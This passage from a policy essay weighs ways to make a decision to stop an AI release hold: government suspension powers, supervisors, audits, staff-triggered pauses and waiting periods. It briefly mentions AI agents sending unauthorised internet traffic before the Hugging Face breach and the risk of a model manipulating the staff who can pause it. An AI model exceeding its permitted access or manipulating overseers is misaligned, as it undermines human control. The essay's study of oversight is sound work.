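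A public authority is supposed to consider harm to people outside the company, which the company's backers can ignore if it doesn't reduce the value of their stakes. The developers partly agree. In its protest against the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set out in law.

One objection to giving the government this power is that it lacks the expertise. The Commerce Department's testing centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. A regulator in this state would have to rely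 on what developers told it.

Britain's institute has found and published faults in leading models, which suggests that the weakness is fixable. But expertise takes time to build, and a government that gets the power to block models before it can evaluate them will more often block safe models and let dangerous ones through. The June order may have been one such mistake, since Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testers considered both the company's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

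Another reply is that politicians would misuse the power. The James Madison Institute warns that a later administration will use a well-intentioned regulatory choke point as a political tool. The Center for American Progress, which wants Congress to create a limited power to restrict models, imagines a president approving one company's model while holding back a competitor's, or giving one party early access before an election.

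Anthropic's case makes this fear reasonable but doesn't confirm it. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute was linked to the June order, and the request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But because the government kept its evidence secret, outsiders can't tell how much the dispute influenced the order.

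The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes rules to make it harder for the government to misuse its power to suspend a public model. Before ordering a suspension, the government would need a written finding of broad and ongoing harm. It would have to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The Commerce Department might have struggled to write such a finding in June, because older models could find the same flaws. The rules could also slow the response to a real emergency, because evidence of ongoing harm may appear only after the damage has started.

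The third objection is that limits on American releases could slow innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models (RANE, 2026). According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the American framework also leaves out open-weight models, and a voluntary process was never likely to restrain Chinese laboratories. If Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's report, attackers still had access to those capabilities after Fable 5 was switched off.

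This objection is weaker when an American model is well ahead, as Mythos Preview was. A delay is then useful for as long as the lead lasts, so a regulator would need to know how long that would be.

### How an outside rule helps a leader who wants to wait

A chief executive who wants to delay a model may worry less about the delay itself than about competitors who don't wait. In the earlier example, a competitor would use a three-month delay to take customers permanently, so a backer who would lose $500 million in an accident gained from the delay only if the chance of an accident was above 20 per cent.

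Suppose a law holds back the competitor's model for the same three months. Customers now have nowhere better to go, and the delay costs the backer perhaps $10 million in postponed sales. The backer gains from waiting if

p × $500 million > $10 million

or whenever p is above 2 per cent. The backer hasn't become any more concerned about outsiders, and the model is as dangerous as before. A chief executive who thinks the chance of an accident is 5 per cent would have had to fight this backer without the law and can count on the backer's support with it.

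Like Anthropic's old pledge, a law also lets a chief executive tell investors that the company has no choice, but the company can't drop a law. Staff who want to launch would have to blame the regulator, and a board could hardly dismiss someone for obeying the law.

These benefits depend on the rule covering competitors. The June order covered only Anthropic, so rivals could keep selling their models for the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline. A chief executive who watched this might decide it was safer not to tell the government about a fault. The Atlantic Council's article warns that companies may stop sharing information if their disclosures can trigger enforcement. A rule that held back every model with similar abilities would reduce that fear, because the company that reported the danger wouldn't be the only one to wait. Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, would apply to all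 the leading American developers.

The rule would help less if it did not cover some competitors. If a Chinese developer could take enough customers during the three months to cost the backer $40 million, the threshold would rise from 2 to 8 per cent. That is still well below 20 per cent, so a national rule could make many delays easier to defend even without an international agreement. The rule would be little help to a chief executive who wanted to wait longer than the law required, because competitors could launch as soon as the period ended.

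## What arrangements would make a decision to stop hold?

Making every competitor wait would require legislation, which Congress hasn't passed. Developers could adopt other arrangements sooner, some alone and some by contract with one another. A new arrangement can help a cautious leader by requiring someone else's consent before the company goes ahead, or by reducing what the company loses by waiting.

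| Arrangement | Who could stop the work | Who pays and can dismiss them | What triggers a stop | Tried by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each decision | The owner, usually an executive | The company | The owner's judgement, after hearing objections | Partly: Anthropic's policy names two posts |
| An independent supervisor | A supervisor inside the company | A shared fund and an outside body | A listed action, such as releasing a model above a set level of ability | No: outside assessors have access but no stop |
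| Published times for building and checking | The company at first, a supervisor later | The company at first | An unfinished review | No public example |
| Internal audit | The board, after an auditor's report | The company pays; the board should control dismissal | A serious finding | Little sign of it for safety as a whole |
| A staff-triggered pause | Any technical employee, briefly; then senior staff and the board | The employer | Suspected extreme danger | Partly: OpenAI, for training |
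| A waiting period | Nobody needs to; an agency could extend it | The government, or the company in a voluntary trial | A much more capable new model | Anthropic, for 14 days |

### A name on every decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to write a record of each important decision before acting on it. The record would include who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. A public summary would name the person responsible. Objectors' names would stay confidential, so that a junior employee could object without being punished. With such a record, outsiders would know who at OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and who approved GPT-6.2 Astra later that autumn.

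The record makes approving a release riskier for the person who signs off, but it gives nobody a new power to stop one, because the owner works for the company. An executive who has to sign a release over the testers' written objection may allow another week of tests, even if the company's backers would rather launch.

A record of objections is ineffective if staff write it after the decision, or if people who ignore warnings face no consequences. It can also start too late, because a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and by then someone may already have classed a serious incident as minor.

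Too much personal blame can also do harm. Surgeons can keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients, and an executive who would take the blame for an accident might similarly block safe models. The proposed remedy is to judge how the owner decided, including whether they answered objections in writing, rather than the outcome. That should reduce the temptation to refuse everything, though it may also reward people who are good at writing justifications. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review.

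### A supervisor with the power to stop

The same authors propose putting an independent team inside each leading developer. Its members would have the same kind of access as today's embedded assessors but, unlike them, could halt a short list of actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting AI agents work outside a test environment. thezvi complained that even the assessors have had less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

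A concern would go first to a named executive, then to the company's board and then to an outside body, with a deadline at each step. The developers would pay the team through a shared fund. Whoever had the power to stop a release would not report to the chief executive, who therefore couldn't dismiss them. The chief executive would also need the agreement of someone with no stake in the company, which no developer's own rules require for ordinary releases.

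Developers would first create this power by contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that the contract would be weakest when it is most needed, because a developer facing a very expensive stop could withdraw or move the work to another country. They hope that investors, insurers and cloud providers will do business only with developers that accept supervision. But a cloud provider that resells models, such as Amazon, would then be enforcing delays that reduce its own sales.

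A developer could also sign the contract but weaken it by negotiating exceptions for its most important work, setting the triggers so high that no model reaches them, or keeping the right to choose the supervisor's staff. Funding is another weak point. The outside body would take no more than 20 per cent of its funding from any one contributor, but if one of five equal contributors left, the other four would each be paying 25 per cent.

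A supervisor who loses nothing from a delay may also refuse too often. The proposal therefore limits emergency stops to a short period that only the outside body can extend, and gives the developer a fast appeal. The outside body would also review the supervisor's decisions not to act, because a supervisor who never uses the power to stop is no more useful than an assessor.

### The supervision of Credit Suisse

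This proposal is modeled on bank supervision, and Credit Suisse is a hard test of that model. The bank came close to insolvency in March 2023, after years of scandals and close scrutiny from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. FINMA (2023) reported that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that required action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risk. It also restricted some of the bank's business and intervened in its pay and management.

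Despite all this, the bank's leaders never found lasting solutions to its organisational faults, and bonuses stayed high even in years of large losses. The main shareholders made little use of their power over pay. When clients withdrew their money, the authorities supported a takeover by UBS, the bank's largest Swiss rival.

FINMA concluded that it had exhausted its legal powers. It asked for the power to impose fines and for a "senior managers regime", which makes named executives answerable for particular parts of a bank. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it had stronger powers and never used the strongest. FINMA was defending its own record, and in its 2024 annual report it accepted criticism that a concession it had made on the bank's capital had no limit in time or amount. On either account, a supervisor found hundreds of faults without changing how the company's leaders behaved. FINMA's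 request for a senior managers regime suggests that a supervisor works better when named executives are also answerable than it does alone.

An AI supervisor could use its strongest power more readily than a bank supervisor, because postponing a model rarely threatens a developer's survival. A drastic public order against a bank can frighten its clients into withdrawing their money, which is a good reason for a supervisor to hesitate. However, the Swiss authorities could still protect the bank's creditors at the last moment, whereas nobody can retrieve a model's weights after the developer has published them.

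### Internal audit and the Boeing 737 MAX

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they report directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could use them. A chief audit executive would propose an audit plan, usually annual, and the board would approve it. The auditors might check whether safety tests measure what they should, whether the model's weights are secure, or whether anyone has released a model without the required approval.

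Auditors have no power to stop a release, but they can inform a board that would otherwise defer to the chief executive. In the earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's model, a board that understood a fifth of decisions left the chief executive with real authority 72 per cent of the time. If audits helped the board understand half of decisions, that figure would fall to 45 per cent. The directors would have less reason to approve whatever they were shown, although nobody would gain a vote and a delay would cost as much as before.

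Audits are slow, however. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so a rapid review would take up about half the time between releases. An audit is more useful for finding a standing problem, such as an approval rule that managers routinely skip, than for settling a dispute a week before a launch.

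In-house auditors know the company's systems and can keep its information confidential, but they work for the organisation they are judging. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive material and may hope to sell the company other services. The paper favours outside specialists working under an internal chief auditor. A chief executive could still make the audit ineffective by cutting its budget, having the auditor dismissed or keeping release decisions out of the audit plan, so the board would need to control the budget, the auditor's dismissal and the plan. At the end of 2025, the paper found little evidence that audits of the leading developers covered how they make decisions.

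Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company's own employees do the official checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, let some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. The committee's preliminary findings (House Transportation Committee, 2020) had already described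 some Boeing employees' conflicts of interest as inherent. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault. An AI developer could likewise pass every audit against its safety framework and still release a dangerous model. Passing is also easier for the developer because it wrote the framework itself.

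The two cases differ in who originally held the power. The FAA delegated part of an authority that it could take back, and it could have refused to certify the plane. American AI developers need no certificate, so they do their own checking by default. Regulators also had two crashes as evidence that something was wrong with the aircraft, while a model that helped someone plan an attack might leave no such evidence.

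### A stop for the staff

An employee who sees a danger during training may not have time to wait for an audit or a board meeting. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests letting any technical employee halt a training run if they suspect extreme and imminent danger. The proposal is for a hypothetical project run by the US government, but a company could copy most of it.

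The employee would tell a designated senior colleague, who would stop the run without needing anyone else's permission. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and whoever was on duty would avoid contact with the model in case it could manipulate people. Within about an hour, the employee would have to justify the pause to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would have the final say on whether to resume the run.

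Longer pauses need more senior approval mainly because of false alarms. If 500 employees can stop a run and each raises one false alarm every five years, the company gets 100 false alarms a year. If senior staff clear each one within an hour, the company loses about 1 per cent of the year. If each pause lasted two weeks, it could hardly train anything. Limiting how long a pause can last without senior approval also restricts what a saboteur could do. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a pause but not start one, which would protect better against sabotage but might be too slow in an emergency.

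The company still pays these employees and can fire them. If managers give poor reviews to people who raise false alarms, or clear every alarm without investigating it, staff will stop using the power. A procedure at the US nuclear regulator could help. An employee who disputes a safety decision can stay anonymous by having someone else argue the case before a panel, ideally made up of people from outside the employee's chain of command.

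OpenAI has tried something similar for training, using automated monitors to raise the alarm. In September 2026, staff were slow to stop a training run, apparently because they were unsure what the existing rule required. Regular drills might have helped more than a stricter rule.

The best-known precedent is a cord in Toyota's factories. Any worker on the production line who suspects a fault can pull it, and production stops while someone deals with the problem. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Toyota's description of the principle, in which equipment stops automatically and calls attention to problems "immediately whenever they occur".

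A carmaker has good reason to want workers to pull the cord and stop the line, since a defect usually costs more to fix after the car has left the factory. An AI developer has the same reason to fix faults that hurt its customers, but less reason to stop a release over a danger to people who aren't its customers. A car worker can also point to the faulty part, while testers and managers may argue for weeks about whether a model's behaviour is dangerous. Factory workers build cars all day, so they get far more practice at stopping than people who release a few models a year.

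Even so, a short staff-triggered pause would have helped in the invented case of the email fault. If the tester could have imposed a 72-hour pause on Monday evening, the directors would have discussed the fault at their Thursday meeting, before the launch instead of after it. The directors had the authority to settle the argument, so the tester would not have had to win it on Monday.

### Two clocks and a waiting period

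Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days, and its only review team needs 80 days for each. The first review ends 80 days after its model is ready, and the delay grows by 20 days with each new model. The seventh review ends 200 days after its model is ready, by which time the company has finished three newer ones. A second team would keep the delay at 80 days.

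Something like this happened before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

Publishing building and review times would not by itself stop a training run or release. Developers would also have to declare in advance which checks they must finish before the next one, and a supervisor would eventually enforce that rule. Until then, a developer could make its numbers look better by measuring building time from a later start or by asking reviewers to check very little. A quick review can also be a bad one, so the two times are useful mainly as a warning.

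Under Dario Amodei's proposal, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its future models, and a qualified agency could extend the period (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The initial delay would be automatic, so nobody would have to argue for it each time. But the rule covers only one kind of internal deployment, so on its own it wouldn't stop a company from selling the model to the public on the first day.

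Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which it can lengthen or abandon as it likes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. According to the same article, Amodei said that postponing the next model's training had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

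The delay to AI progress as a whole would be modest. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, and a 14-day wait by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used a model from Lifland's organisation and found that a 60-day wait would delay AI far more capable than people by about four months. Researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree partly because they share a model, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. But both fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

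A developer could avoid the wait by claiming that its new model was not much more capable than the last, or by improving its models in many small steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests some defences. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact weights, and the wait would start then. The developer would have to compare each new version with the last model that had completed its wait, so small steps would eventually add up. It would face a penalty for wrongly claiming an exemption, and the auditor could allow early use only to deal with a specific emergency.

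### Losing ground to less careful rivals

Joe Benton, who resigned from an Anthropic safety team in September 2026, wrote that safety researchers feel trapped because "less conscientious people" will take their place if they stop. Similarly, a company that accepts a supervisor or a long wait worries that less conscientious competitors will take its place.

A developer can name its decision-makers and publish its review times without waiting for other developers, since doing so reveals little about its models to competitors. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that the binding stops take effect only after a set number of developers have signed an agreement. That number is hard to choose. If all five leading developers must sign, any one of them can block the agreement. If four are enough, the fifth may do better by staying out and taking the others' customers.

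Companies that agree to slow down together may break American competition law. In September Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asked the government to consider waivers that would let companies coordinate safety standards, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also wanted common limits on the pace of development and acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. A waiver would need narrow terms, because companies allowed to discuss delaying a dangerous model could also agree to delay a harmless one and keep prices up.

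An American contract or waiver would not bind foreign developers. Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would pause AI research now to try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. But according to Scientific American, Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on missile treaties. Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, each side inspected the other's missile sites. Inspecting AI developers would be harder, because inspectors would have to establish what a company was doing with a model on computers it also used for ordinary work.
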